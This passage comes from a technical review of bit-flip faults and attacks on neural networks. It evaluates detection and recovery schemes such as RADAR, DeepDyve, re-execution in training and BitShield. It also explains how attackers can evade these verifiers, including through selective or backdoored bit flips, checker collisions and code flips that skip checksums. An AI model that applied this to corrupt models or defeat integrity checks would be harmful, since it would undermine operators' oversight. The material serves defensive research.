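The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Protected on-chip memory holds the signatures, and the system recomputes them whenever it fetches weights from main memory.

Flipping the top bit of a weight changes M by exactly 128, which always changes S_B. For example, a group of four weights, 5, 20, −3 and 10, has a sum of 32, so both signature bits are 0. If the 5 becomes −123, the sum falls to −96. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives −1, an odd number, so S_B becomes 1 and the system detects the flip.

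Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out. If the −3 also becomes 125, the sum returns to 32 and the signature looks correct. To prevent this, RADAR reverses the signs of some weights, chosen by a secret key, before adding. If the key selects the −3, the intact sum is 38 and the two flips change it to −218, which changes S_A. RADAR also forms each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, so several flips are less likely to land in one group.

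Zeroing works because the attack mostly hits small weights. RADAR simulated 100 attacks on ResNet-20 with ten flips each, and 844 of the 1,000 attacked weights had values between −32 and 32. Zeroing such a weight changes it far less than the flip did. In the example, zeroing the group reduces the error in the first weight from 128 to 5, but it also erases three healthy weights. Larger groups need less storage for signatures, but zeroing one erases more healthy weights.

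The table shows accuracy after attacks with ten flips:

| Network | Intact | Attacked | Group size | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 8 | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 32 | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.79% | 0.18% | 128 | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.79% | 0.18% | 512 | 60.69% |

According to the RADAR paper's abstract, zeroing restores ResNet-18's accuracy to above 69%, but no result in the paper's table is that high. The best accuracy after only five flips is 67.51%. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from flips that RADAR misses, since it detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 on this network.

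Zeroing makes the model usable again but doesn't restore the original. In the best ResNet-18 case, accuracy is 3.46 points lower than before the attack, so at least 3.46% of images now get a different label than the intact model gave them. With groups of 512, the share is at least 9.1%. These changed labels are still harmful faults, and the system no longer flags them.

In simulation, RADAR added 5.27% to the running time of ResNet-20 with groups of 8, and 1.83% to that of ResNet-18 with groups of 512. The signatures took up 8.2 KB and 5.6 KB. For ResNet-18, a cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, added about five times as much time and needed 36.4 KB.

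Zeroing is best as a stopgap until the system can reload, because each further attack leads to more weights being deleted. *MILR* (2020) cites earlier work in which zeroing reduced the damage from bit flips, but accuracy still fell considerably at higher error rates. MILR instead recalculates lost weights from the relation between a layer's inputs, weights and outputs. For example, if a layer with one weight turns an input of 3 into an output of 15, the weight must be 5. This method can recover a whole layer, and the tests included layers in which random numbers had replaced every weight.

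Other methods are designed to avoid both reloading and zeroing. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes a way to locate flipped bits in a language model and recover from them without retraining. *SANAI* protects some of a network's weights by hiding error-correcting codes for them in its other weights. In a test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it protected the layers containing the 1% of weights whose corruption does the most damage. These layers make up about a quarter of the model. Accuracy stayed at 95.0% when each bit in them had a 6% chance of flipping, but the test assumed that no errors reached the weights that carry the codes.

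### Moving the work or withholding the answer

Repairing the weights doesn't help if the processor is defective, because it will keep multiplying correct weights incorrectly. The work then has to move to other hardware. A system without a spare machine may have to stop until someone replaces the faulty part.

An operator who already runs several copies of a model can use fewer resources by sending the flagged input to another copy for its second run. That copy has its own processor and memory, so the second run would correct the stop-sign error in both cases in the table. DeepDyve's rule would then work against persistent corruption too, unless the same attack or corrupted file had affected both copies.

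A system can also refuse to answer, which doesn't repair the fault but keeps a wrong answer from doing damage. A hospital can then pass the scan to a radiologist. A moving car still needs an answer, so it might hand control to a secondary system, an option the RADAR paper mentions. Refusal also makes false positives harmful again, because the system withholds answers when the hardware is working. If DeepDyve refused to answer whenever the models still disagreed after the second run, it would reject 8.38% of CIFAR-10 images and 1.25% of traffic signs on healthy hardware.

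### Repeating a training step

During training, the system has to repeat a faulty computation before the error enters the weights. Otherwise the optimizer turns a transient fault into persistent corruption, and repeating the next step won't remove it. Operators usually return to a checkpoint, an earlier saved state of the training run, and lose the progress made since. Altenbernd and colleagues tested whether repeating only the latest step would be enough in their April 2026 work on faults in language-model training.

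Their detector tracks R, the typical size of the weight updates in whichever part of the model has the largest ones. It flags a step if R has changed since the previous step by more than

μ / (α√ΔG).

Here μ is the average change in R during the warm-up at the start of training, ΔG is the increase in the size of the gradient since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. The team chose α = 0.05, which caused no false alarms in fault-free training. With this setting, the limit is 20 times the average change when the size of the gradient rises by 1, and twice the average when it rises by 100. If the gradient hasn't grown, the limit is infinite, so a sudden change in R alone never triggers a flag. The detector also flags any gradient whose size is infinite or undefined.

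The team trained Llama-type models of three sizes for 10,000 steps. Faults began about once every 100 steps, lasted between one and five steps, and affected two computations in the backward pass that earlier tests had shown to be especially sensitive. The table gives the average loss at the end, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Runs | No faults | Faults | Faults, flagged steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
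| 60 million | 12 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 6 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

When no steps were repeated, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. Repeating the flagged steps removed this delay. Running the detector added about 1% to the time per step on the smallest model and less on the larger ones.

Like DeepDyve, these results assume that the repeated run is free of faults, because the team switched off fault injection during the repeated steps. The experiment shows that the detector catches the faults that matter and that training recovers after a clean second run, but not that the second run would be clean on a faulty machine. Many of the simulated faults lasted several steps, and a real fault of that length could still be active when the machine repeats the step. Altenbernd and colleagues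 acknowledge that this can happen, and that frequent faults could add so much overhead from repeated steps that the operator has to replace the device. RetryTrigger and TrainSDC also repeat suspicious steps, so they are open to the same problem.

Altenbernd and colleagues compare the second run with the first, which DeepDyve does not do. On healthy hardware, both runs should give the same change in R, which would mean that the flag was a false alarm. If the first run was faulty, the second will probably differ, because a GPU doesn't always assign the same work to the same circuits. This test can't detect a corrupted weight, because it affects both runs equally.

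### What the delay costs

If flags are rare, re-execution lowers average throughput only slightly, by about 1% in DeepDyve's traffic-sign system. Most images take no extra time, but a flagged image takes about twice as long as usual.

The delay from re-execution matters in a real-time system, where a late answer may be useless or dangerous. Suppose the traffic-sign model takes 30 milliseconds per image, and the car needs each answer within 40. The two models agree on 98.75% of images, and those answers arrive on time. The other 1.25% take 60 milliseconds and miss the deadline. Re-execution raises the average time by less than half a millisecond, but at 25 images per second, the car still misses a deadline about every three seconds. The misses may come in clusters, because consecutive video frames show the same hard-to-read sign.

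The designer has to reserve 60 milliseconds for every image, enough to run the task model twice, to guarantee that a second run finishes in time. The checker model still saves energy, but it doesn't shorten the guaranteed response time. If a brief error is acceptable, the car could act on the first answer and correct it when the second arrives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real-time systems must account for the delay, but they report only the loss of throughput.

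The other responses have different worst-case delays. RADAR already checks the weights during every run, and writing zeros takes very little time, so the designer can plan for the delay. Reloading takes longer, and the time may depend on how busy the disk or network is. A training run has no such deadlines, so its operator can judge a remedy by the time it takes on average.

### When to stop repeating and start repairing

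Re-execution takes few resources and is worth trying first, as long as it has a good chance of working. *A Time Redundancy Approach to TMR Failures Using Fault-State Likelihoods* (Shin and Kim, 1994) studies when to use it in systems where three processors do the same task and vote on the result. If there is no majority, the system can run the task again on the same hardware, or it can replace the hardware, reload the program and data, and restart. Shin and Kim estimate that over 90% of faults are not permanent, so another run usually succeeds. But each failed run makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Their method updates this probability after every attempt and switches to replacement once another run has the higher expected overhead.

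The probability can change quickly. Suppose that 90% of faults are transient, that a transient fault has a 5% chance of spoiling the next run as well, and that a persistent one always does. After one failed re-execution, the probability that the fault is persistent is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

After two failures, it is about 98%. With these numbers, a third attempt would almost certainly be wasted.

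In DeepDyve, a mismatch that remains after re-execution is much weaker evidence of a persistent fault, because the checker and task model also disagree on some clean inputs. Those mismatches remain however often the task model runs. If the system reloaded its weights each time, it would do so for about one in twelve CIFAR-10 images. An exact check of the weights can prevent most of these needless reloads:

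1. Run the task model again. If its new label matches the checker model's, output it.
2. If the mismatch remains, compute a fresh signature of all the weights and compare it with the stored one.
3. If the signatures differ, reload the weights from the trusted copy and run the input again.
4. If they match, output the task model's label and record the mismatch.
5. If such mismatches become much more common than they were in tests on healthy hardware, move the work to another machine.

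A system without signatures can reload when mismatches become too frequent. On CIFAR-10, two intact models disagree on an average of 1.7 out of 20 images, while a task model that only guesses would disagree with the checker on about 18. The system could reload if at least 10 out of 20 images still cause a mismatch after re-execution. If the images are independent, intact models would reach this limit in about one in 700,000 batches of 20, and a model reduced to guessing would almost always reach it in the first batch. But counting mismatches won't detect a backdoor that changes answers only for the few images that contain its trigger.

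## False positives, false negatives and the rarity of faults

How much an operator can infer from a mismatch depends on how often the comparator misses a harmful fault, how often it flags a sound computation, and how common faults are. Li and colleagues measured the first two for DeepDyve by deliberately damaging task models.

### What DeepDyve caught and missed

The tests covered CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with all weights stored as 8-bit integers. In each random trial, Li and colleagues flipped randomly chosen bits in the model and had it classify one randomly chosen image. In a second set of tests, they damaged the model with the bit-flip attack. For comparison, they ran the range check that flags activations beyond 1.1 times the recorded limits. The table gives the share of harmful faults that each verifier missed when all errors had the same impact:

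| Data set | Random flips, DeepDyve | Random flips, range check | Attack, DeepDyve | Attack, range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.06% | 90.87% | 2.15% | 55.52% |
| German traffic signs | 5.07% | 96.85% | 0.79% | 99.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.21% | 86.99% | 0.37% | 1.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.02% | 87.34% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Each miss rate and the published coverage for the same test add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

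DeepDyve missed far more random faults than attacks. Li and colleagues found that the attack changed the values inside the damaged networks more than random flips did, which makes its damage easier to detect.

Which images the faults affect probably matters too. To miss a harmful fault, the checker model must give the same wrong label as the damaged task model, so it must disagree with the intact one. On CIFAR-10, the intact models disagree on 8.38% of images. If random faults were equally likely to change the label of any image, DeepDyve could miss at most about 8% of harmful faults (slightly more after class merging), but it missed 24%. The faults must have changed labels more often on images that the two models already disagreed about. This is plausible because a small disturbance can change a label only if two classes had nearly equal scores, and a small checker model is likely to get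 such images wrong.

The range check caught about 99% of the attack's wrong labels on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, nearly as many as DeepDyve, with hardly any extra computation, although Li and colleagues describe it as unsuitable against malicious faults. The simulation probably computed activations in a format wider than 8 bits, because the range check could not have caught so many wrong labels if the activations had also been limited to 8 bits.

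Differences of a few percentage points in these results may not mean much. For the traffic signs, the paper reports coverage of 98.15% in its tests of class merging but 94.93% in the comparison with the range check. For CIFAR-100, the two figures are 74.33% and 80.79%. The range check's results varied even more. It missed 55.52% of the attack's wrong labels on CIFAR-10 in the tests with equal impacts and 33.45% in those with unequal impacts, although the impacts don't affect what it flags. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap. They may have run the attack separately for each test and hit different bits.

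### The claim of 90% less risk for 10% more computation

According to the paper's abstract, risk falls by 90% for a computational overhead of around 10%. With random faults and equal impacts, only the traffic-sign dataset meets both targets, with 94.93% coverage at 2.56% overhead. CIFAR-10 meets the overhead target at 9.11%, but its coverage is about 76%. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet miss both targets. Their overheads were 27.48% and 36.91% before class merging, and merging barely changed them.

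The 9.88% overhead for CIFAR-100 comes from the version that gives no weight to three-quarters of the classes. Under the bit-flip attack, coverage was at least 97.85% on all four data sets, so the part of the claim about coverage holds for attacks.

Weighted coverage can also hide a large increase in misses. In the CIFAR-10 tests with unequal impacts, the merged checker model had a weighted coverage of 82.98% under random faults but missed 43.29% of the harmful faults. An operator who cares about every wrong label would be better off without the merge.

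### Almost every flag is false

On CIFAR-10, the comparator falsely flags 8.38% of clean images. Re-execution reduces the whole system's false-positive rate to zero, but an operator has to use the comparator's rate to interpret a single flag.

Suppose that one inference in a million is harmfully faulty. This rate is only an illustration. Among a million CIFAR-10 images, the comparator then raises about 83,800 false flags and an average of 0.76 true ones. In general, if p is the share of inferences that are harmfully faulty, c the coverage and f the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged inference is faulty is

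P(fault | flag) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

For CIFAR-10, this is about one in 110,000. The flag makes a fault nine times as likely as before, but nine in a million is still very unlikely. The same assumption gives these results for the other data sets:

| Verifier | False flags per million | True flags per million | False flags for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDyve, traffic signs | 12,500 | 0.95 | 13,000 |
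| DeepDyve, CIFAR-10 | 83,800 | 0.76 | 110,000 |
| DeepDyve, Tiny-ImageNet | 208,100 | 0.83 | 251,000 |
| DeepDyve, CIFAR-100 | 241,800 | 0.81 | 299,000 |
| Range check, CIFAR-10 | 400 | 0.09 | 4,400 |

A flag from the range check is about 25 times better evidence of a fault than a comparator mismatch on the same data set, although the range check misses most faults. Better coverage wouldn't help the comparator much here. Even if it caught every fault on CIFAR-10, it would still raise 83,800 false flags for each true one. For half of its flags to be true, its false-positive rate would have to fall below one in a million.

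Software that detects intruders in computer systems has the same problem. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits such software. When intrusions are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct alarms even if only a small share of ordinary events trigger them.

The real rate of hardware faults is probably much lower than one per million images. At one per million, a car that classifies 25 images per second would get a wrong label from a fault about every 11 hours. Li and colleagues cite a limit of ten failures per billion hours from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles.

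*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent data corruption because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and the paper calls these figures a lower bound. Among machine-learning accelerators known to be defective, the median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked running time, or about one every 45 days.

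If such a chip handled 100 images per second and each wrong output corrupted the result for one image, about one result in 390 million would be corrupt. Both assumptions are illustrative, since the chips were running training workloads and a wrong intermediate result often leaves the label unchanged. DeepDyve's comparator would then raise about 43 million false flags on CIFAR-10 for each true one, even on a chip known to be bad. However, some chips are far worse than the median, and attacks don't follow a hardware failure rate.

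### What a flag may cost

A system can tolerate this many false flags only if responding to each one takes little computation. Running DeepDyve on a million CIFAR-10 images takes about as much extra computation as 91,100 runs of the task model. If those images contain one harmful transient fault, the system corrects 0.76 errors on average, or one for every 120,000 extra runs. The checker model is therefore worth using only if correcting an error is worth more than 120,000 runs of the task model. For traffic signs, the figure is about 27,000 runs. Correcting a missed stop sign could easily be worth that much computation, but correcting a wrong label in a photo album hardly ever would be.

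Other responses to an alarm take far more work than a second run. If a hospital sent every mismatch to a radiologist, almost none would turn out to be caused by a hardware fault. People who see that many false alarms may stop responding to them. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of faults in hardware that detects malicious software, notes that operators may lose trust in a detector with too many false alarms and disable it. The faults it would have caught then go undetected.

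The second run provides much better evidence of a fault than the first flag if the system compares the results of the two runs, as Altenbernd and colleagues do in training. DeepDyve doesn't compare them, but an operator could add the comparison and record every changed label and the machine that produced it.

Such records could be useful because bad chips tend to repeat their errors. Mitra and colleagues confirmed this for the defective chips they tested, although a chip may not fail every time it runs the same program. On one widely used server platform, several days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines. Google's monitoring system, which checks for known warning signs and suspicious events, found 49%. A label that changes on the second run would be a good addition to those warning signs.

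### Counting mismatches over time

A second run won't reveal a corrupted weight, so the operator must look at many inputs together. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar suggestion for detecting intruders. Acting on every signal wastes effort because most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

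This approach suits persistent corruption because one fault can spoil many outputs. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a test under a proton beam in which an image classifier gave 61 correct answers and then labelled the next 39 images "bird", although none of them showed a bird. The outputs kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system reported no error.

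The researchers did not use a checker model, but the effect of one is easy to estimate. Suppose it agreed with the intact classifier as often as DeepDyve's checker did on CIFAR-10 and rarely mistook these pictures for birds. Nearly all of the 39 wrong answers would then cause a mismatch. An alarm set to trigger after eight mismatches in a row would go off about 0.2 seconds after the corruption began. If the hardware were healthy and the images independent, the same alarm would go off by chance about once every four months.

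A count over a fixed number of inputs is less strict, because a single accidental match doesn't reset it. Over 50 CIFAR-10 images, an intact pair of models disagrees about 4 times (50 × 0.0838), while a task model reduced to guessing among ten classes disagrees with its checker about 45 times. If the system raises an alarm at 20 mismatches and the images are independent, an intact pair would trigger a false alarm in fewer than one in 800 million batches. The guessing model would almost certainly trigger the alarm in its first batch.

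The original bit-flip attack ruins the model for nearly all inputs, so this count would catch it quickly. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) describe a more selective attack that makes the model mistake one chosen class for another. In the stealthy version, the attacker also tries to keep the other classes correct when choosing which bits to flip. They tested it on a real computer using Rowhammer. Two bit flips in a VGG-11 network for CIFAR-10 redirected 98.6% of the images in the chosen class, while accuracy on the other classes was still 80.6%.

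About five of every 50 CIFAR-10 images belong to the chosen class, so the attack adds about five mismatches. VGG-11's normal accuracy was 91.6%, so the damage to other classes may add another five. If the models normally disagree about as often as DeepDyve's, the number of mismatches rises from 4 to about 14, which is usually still below the limit of 20.

A more selective attack is much harder to notice. Let n be the number of inputs, d the normal rate of disagreement, and q the share of inputs whose label the attack changes. The attack adds about qn mismatches, while random variation in the normal count is about √(nd(1 − d)). The extra mismatches reach five times that variation when

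n = 25d(1 − d)/q².

The system needs a hundred times as many inputs when the attack changes a tenth as many labels. With d = 8.38%, it needs about 190 inputs if the attack changes 10% of labels, 19,000 if it changes 1%, and 1.9 million if it changes 0.1%.

An attack that redirected only one of 1,000 equally common classes would change 0.1% of labels, adding on average one mismatch per 20 batches of 50 images. Counting mismatches over more batches might not help, because ordinary changes in the inputs, such as more photographs taken at dusk, can easily change the normal disagreement rate by more than 0.1 percentage points.

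The published attacks are not that precise. When Rakin and colleagues made ResNet-18 mistake hens for geese, the attack lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.23% to 59.48%, so a long enough count would probably show many other errors. Accuracy fell less on CIFAR-10, where one attack on ResNet-20 lowered it from 91.9% to 88.3%.

The operator could also keep a separate count of mismatches for each label the checker model gives. If the task model labels nearly every hen as a goose, almost every image that the checker model correctly labels "hen" will cause a mismatch. With 1,000 equally common classes, about five hens appear in 5,000 images, so the pattern could become visible long before 1.9 million images. Each class would need its own limit, because models disagree more about some classes than others.

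### Why published rates are hard to compare

Researchers use the word "detection" for several different things:

| Method | What counts as one case | Faults in the test | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDyve, CIFAR-10 | a wrong label caused by a fault | random flips | 75.94% |
| HASHTAG, ResNet-20 | an attacked model | 50 bit-flip attacks | 100% |
| SANAI, first code | a flipped bit | every bit position equally often | 100% |
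| TrainSDC, Llama 3.2-1B | an injected fault in the forward pass, harmful or not | 10 to 100,000 changed values | 43% to 86% |

A detector can miss many individual flips and still detect almost every attack, because catching one flip is enough to reveal an attack. For example, a verifier that has a 30% chance of catching each flip, independently of the others, will detect 97% of attacks with ten flips. The method by Hosseini and colleagues caught every attack but in some cases only 70% of the flips.

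A detection rate measured on evenly distributed bit flips can overstate how well a verifier catches attacks. *SANAI* reports tests with 8,774 flips at each of the eight bit positions. A verifier that caught every flip except those of the sign bit would score 87.5% in such a test. It might still miss most attacks, because attackers prefer the sign bit.

The measured detection rate also depends on the size of the injected faults. For TrainSDC on Llama, Xia and colleagues report an overall rate of 71%, averaged over equal numbers of tests with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 corrupted values. The rate for ten values was 43%, which would be a better guide if most real faults changed only a few values.

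Studies of language models differ in what they count as damage. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists the measures used in several of them, including accuracy, perplexity, the rate of silent corruption, and the success of an attack in removing a model's safeguards. None of these measures gives the share of changed outputs that got worse.

Accuracy can also stay the same when a fault changes the answers, for example if one correct answer becomes wrong and one wrong answer becomes correct. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports average accuracy after a single random bit flip. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, three models solved 42.43% on average without faults. This fell to 40.18% after a flip in a value computed while processing the prompt, and to 38.23% after a flip in a weight. Despite these small drops, faults may often change the output, because many changes don't affect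 the score. The drops also can't be compared with DeepDyve's coverage, which counts only faults that changed the label.

False-positive rates have the same problem. DeepDyve's 8.38% is a share of clean images, while the weight classifier's 12% is probably a share of networks with harmless flips. TrainSDC's rate of 0.061% per training step is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.34%. SANAI's tests found no false alarms on 100 images. A trained detector with that result could still have a true rate of about 3%, but SANAI's codes are exact, so intact weights pass the check whatever the image.

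Even the number of faults in a single experiment can be ambiguous. The irradiated classifier gave 39 wrong answers out of 100, but the researchers treat them as one event with 39 affected outputs. A verifier that missed the first wrong answer and flagged the second would at that point have 50% coverage if each answer counts separately, and 100% if all 39 count as one event.

Quoting a result outside its original setting can add to the confusion. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) pairs RetryTrigger's result on its best model with the average share of repeated runs, which it presents as the execution overhead.

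## Attacks on the verifier and corruption that escapes it

A system with a checker model has two networks that can fail. Li and colleagues discuss faults in the checker model alone, faults in both models, and attacks on inputs where the two models already disagree. They argue that none of these is a serious threat to DeepDyve, but they did not test this by attacking the checker model.

### When only the checker is corrupted

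DeepDyve always outputs a label from the task model, so a fault in the checker model can't change the answer. Li and colleagues expect such a fault only to add delay, but the delay can be large. Suppose a bit-flip attack reduces the CIFAR-10 checker model to guessing among the ten classes. It then disagrees with the task model on about 90% of images, and each disagreement makes the task model run again, so the overhead rises from 9.18% to about 91%. A car that has time for only one run per image would miss its deadline on about 90% of images.

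The guessing checker model would still catch about 90% of faults, compared with 76% for the intact checker model, because it misses a wrong label only if it guesses the same one. It reaches this coverage by sending nearly every image back for a second run.

Selective corruption of the checker adds little running time but weakens the protection. Suppose an attacker makes a traffic-sign checker model label stop signs as yield signs. As long as the task model is intact, the only effect is a second run whenever a stop sign appears. If a fault then makes the task model answer "yield" as well, the labels match and the error goes undetected. Stop signs are a small share of all images, so an operator who watches only the average overhead probably won't notice the extra runs.

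Counting mismatches separately for each class could reveal the change, but not which model has changed. An operator who reloads only the task model would replace the intact one. Checking both models' signatures would identify the corrupted one.

Li and colleagues suggest protecting the checker model with hardening techniques such as a secure enclave, an isolated area that other software can't read or change. They consider the overhead reasonable because the checker model is small. At the width chosen for CIFAR-10, it has roughly 0.7 million weights (58.2 million × 0.11²), or 0.7 MB at eight bits each. The Tiny-ImageNet checker model is probably closer to 20 MB, which is harder to fit into protected memory. The comparator needs the same protection, because an attacker who can change its output can defeat the check without altering the checker model.

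### When both models are corrupted

If both models are faulty, the comparator passes a wrong answer whenever their labels match. For random faults, Li and colleagues calculate the probability of a match as

P(collision) = Σ pᵢqᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the faulty task model outputs class i, and qᵢ is the same probability for the checker model. With three classes, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for one model and 40%, 40% and 20% for the other give 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 36%. The table compares their results with the rate for two models that pick labels evenly at random:

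| Data set | Classes | Collision probability | Even random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.9% | 10% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 2.77% | 2.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.87% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.49% | 0.5% |

A collision also requires both models to fail on the same input. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful fault and the faults are independent, both will fail and agree on about nine CIFAR-10 images in 100 trillion.

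The formula treats the two wrong labels as independent, although both models receive the same image. Suppose half the images show dogs, which faulty models always label "cat", and half show trucks, which they always label "car". Each model then outputs "cat" and "car" equally often, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the two labels match, when in fact they match on every image. Real faults are less regular, but labeling dogs as cats was the most common error in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the true collision rate is probably higher than 8.9%. This hardly matters for random faults, because two simultaneous faults are so rare.

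If an attacker makes both models always output "yield", the formula gives a collision probability of 100% however many classes there are, because p and q are both 1 for that class and 0 for all others. The targeted attack on VGG-11 redirected 98.6% of the images in one class. If it worked equally well on a checker model, and its failures on the two models were independent, both would give the attacker's label for about 97% of the images in that class.

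Li and colleagues reply that injecting faults at two specific positions at once is very difficult, because Rowhammer depends on where the weak memory cells are. The attacker does need suitable cells for both models, but flips in stored weights persist, so the two attacks can happen at different times. The second attack isn't necessary against DeepDyve as published, because re-execution doesn't repair a corrupted weight in the task model. Making the two models' answers match matters more against a system that reloads the weights or withholds the answer when a mismatch remains.

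### Inputs on which the models already disagree

If the intact task model labels an image "dog" and the intact checker model labels it "cat", a fault that changes the task model's answer to "cat" makes the two answers match, and the comparator accepts the corrupted answer. An attacker could target such images.

Li and colleagues call this attack daunting because the attacker would have to recognize such an image as it arrives and inject the fault before the task model finishes. That is a good argument when the images come from someone else and the fault is transient, but it is weaker when the attacker supplies the image, because an attacker with copies of both models can check beforehand whether they disagree. Under the DeepDyve threat model, the attacker already has full knowledge of the network, and a persistent bit flip doesn't need precise timing.

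Distillation may make the checker model's weaknesses more like the task model's. The models have different weights, so a bit flip in one doesn't affect the other. But the checker model learns from distillation which classes are hard for the task model to separate, and faults tend to cause errors between those classes. Li and colleagues did not compare their checker models with ones trained only on the true labels, which would show whether distillation lowers coverage.

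Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, provides some indirect evidence. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) trained a substitute network on the labels that a target network gave. Inputs altered to fool the substitute often fooled the target too. A distilled checker model similarly imitates the task model, so it may often make the same error on such an input. The comparator would be right to pass that error, since no hardware fault caused it, but the checker would offer little protection against altered inputs.

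An attacker can make DeepDyve waste computation without flipping any bits. About one in twelve ordinary CIFAR-10 images causes a second run, and sending the same image again causes another. DeepDyve reruns an input at most once per submission, which limits the overhead to about 101% on this data set. Li and colleagues did not test inputs designed to cause mismatches. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2021) tested a similar attack on networks that save time by stopping early on easy images, and their altered images removed most of the savings. The same approach would probably work on DeepDyve, where an altered image only has to change one model's label and not the other's.

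### Corruption that looks normal

Range checks and trained detectors rely on symptoms of corruption, and an attacker can choose changes that cause few of them. In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-Precision Models* (2024), Benedek, Levy and Sharif describe weight changes that keep floating-point values within their original distribution. A range check on the stored weights won't find these changes because it relies on damaging weights being outliers.

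*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen input while it continues to classify others normally. The attack needs fewer than eight bit flips on average in an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, according to *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It breaks the assumption that a corrupted model makes noticeably more errors, because accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes and the mismatch rate stays about the same.

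*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who helped to train the model. The attacker releases a network that behaves normally but can be made malicious with an average of one bit flip. This breaks the assumption that the model was safe when the defender received it. It also undermines any defence that relies on making the attacker flip many bits.

An exact check of all the weights can catch all three attacks, because a hash comparison doesn't depend on whether the new value looks normal or which inputs it affects. A signature can't reveal that someone prepared the model before release, since the defender computes it from the prepared weights. It does reveal the later flip, and HASHTAG's hash always detects a change to a single weight. These checks depend on the program that runs them, which an attacker may also be able to change.

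### Altering the program instead of the weights

In *BITSHIELD* (2025), Chen, Yuan and colleagues showed that bit flips in a program's machine code can ruin a network without changing any weights. They studied networks that a compiler had turned into standalone programs, which contain both the weights and the instructions for using them. They flipped every bit of the instructions in 13 such programs, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip.

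On average, 2.88% of these bits could each reduce the network to guessing if flipped, and every program had more than 11,000 such bits. About 81% of these fatal flips also made the program give the same label for most inputs, which makes collisions likely. For DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, storing the weights as 8-bit integers lowered the share of fatal bits from 2.79% to 0.52%, but the quantized program was longer and still had 13,944 of them.

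A bit flip can disable a verifier by changing its code. In one example, the flip turns an instruction that copies a value into one that returns from the current function. The processor then skips the rest of the function, including any checksum comparison in it, even if the checksum is mathematically sound. This attack works on verifiers that share attackable memory with the network, but not on a check that runs in separate, protected hardware.

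Chen and colleagues respond with a two-part defence. The first part compares a checksum of the program's code with a stored value before each layer and crashes the program if they differ. An attacker may be able to skip this comparison, so the second part, the semantic integrity guard, uses the checksum in its own arithmetic.

The guard starts from the network's output probabilities and measures how far they are from a pure guess, in which every class has the same probability. It then computes the gradient of this distance for the weights of the last layer and adds up the absolute values. Before deployment, the defender records the smallest, average and largest totals on the training data. During operation, the total should lie between

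lower limit = smallest − 0.3 × (average − smallest)

and

upper limit = largest + 0.3 × (largest − average).

If the recorded totals are 2, 5 and 10, the limits are 1.1 and 11.5. The guard works without a correct label, and it can react to corruption in either the code or the weights.

To protect the guard itself, the compiler scrambles some of the numbers the guard needs by XORing them with the checksum of the intact code. At run time, the program recomputes the checksum and uses it to unscramble them. For example, if a number is 5 and the checksum is 3, the scrambled value is 5 ⊕ 3 = 6, and the correct checksum recovers the number because 6 ⊕ 3 = 5. If a bit flip in the code changes the checksum to 7, the guard gets 6 ⊕ 7 = 1 instead, and its total will probably fall outside the limits. Skipping the unscrambling also produces wrong numbers. The design still ends in an ordinary comparison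 with the two limits, which Chen and colleagues leave to the user to implement and which needs its own protection.

BitShield was tested against simulated attackers who knew every detail of it and could flip only certain bits, based on measurements of real DDR4 memory. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without detection or a crash. None of 5,000 attacks on the code succeeded, whereas all of them succeeded on unprotected programs. Of 2,500 attacks on the weights, 187 (7.48%) succeeded, compared with 96.24% without protection. When attackers could avoid up to 90% of the bits that affected the guard, their success rate rose to 15.29%.

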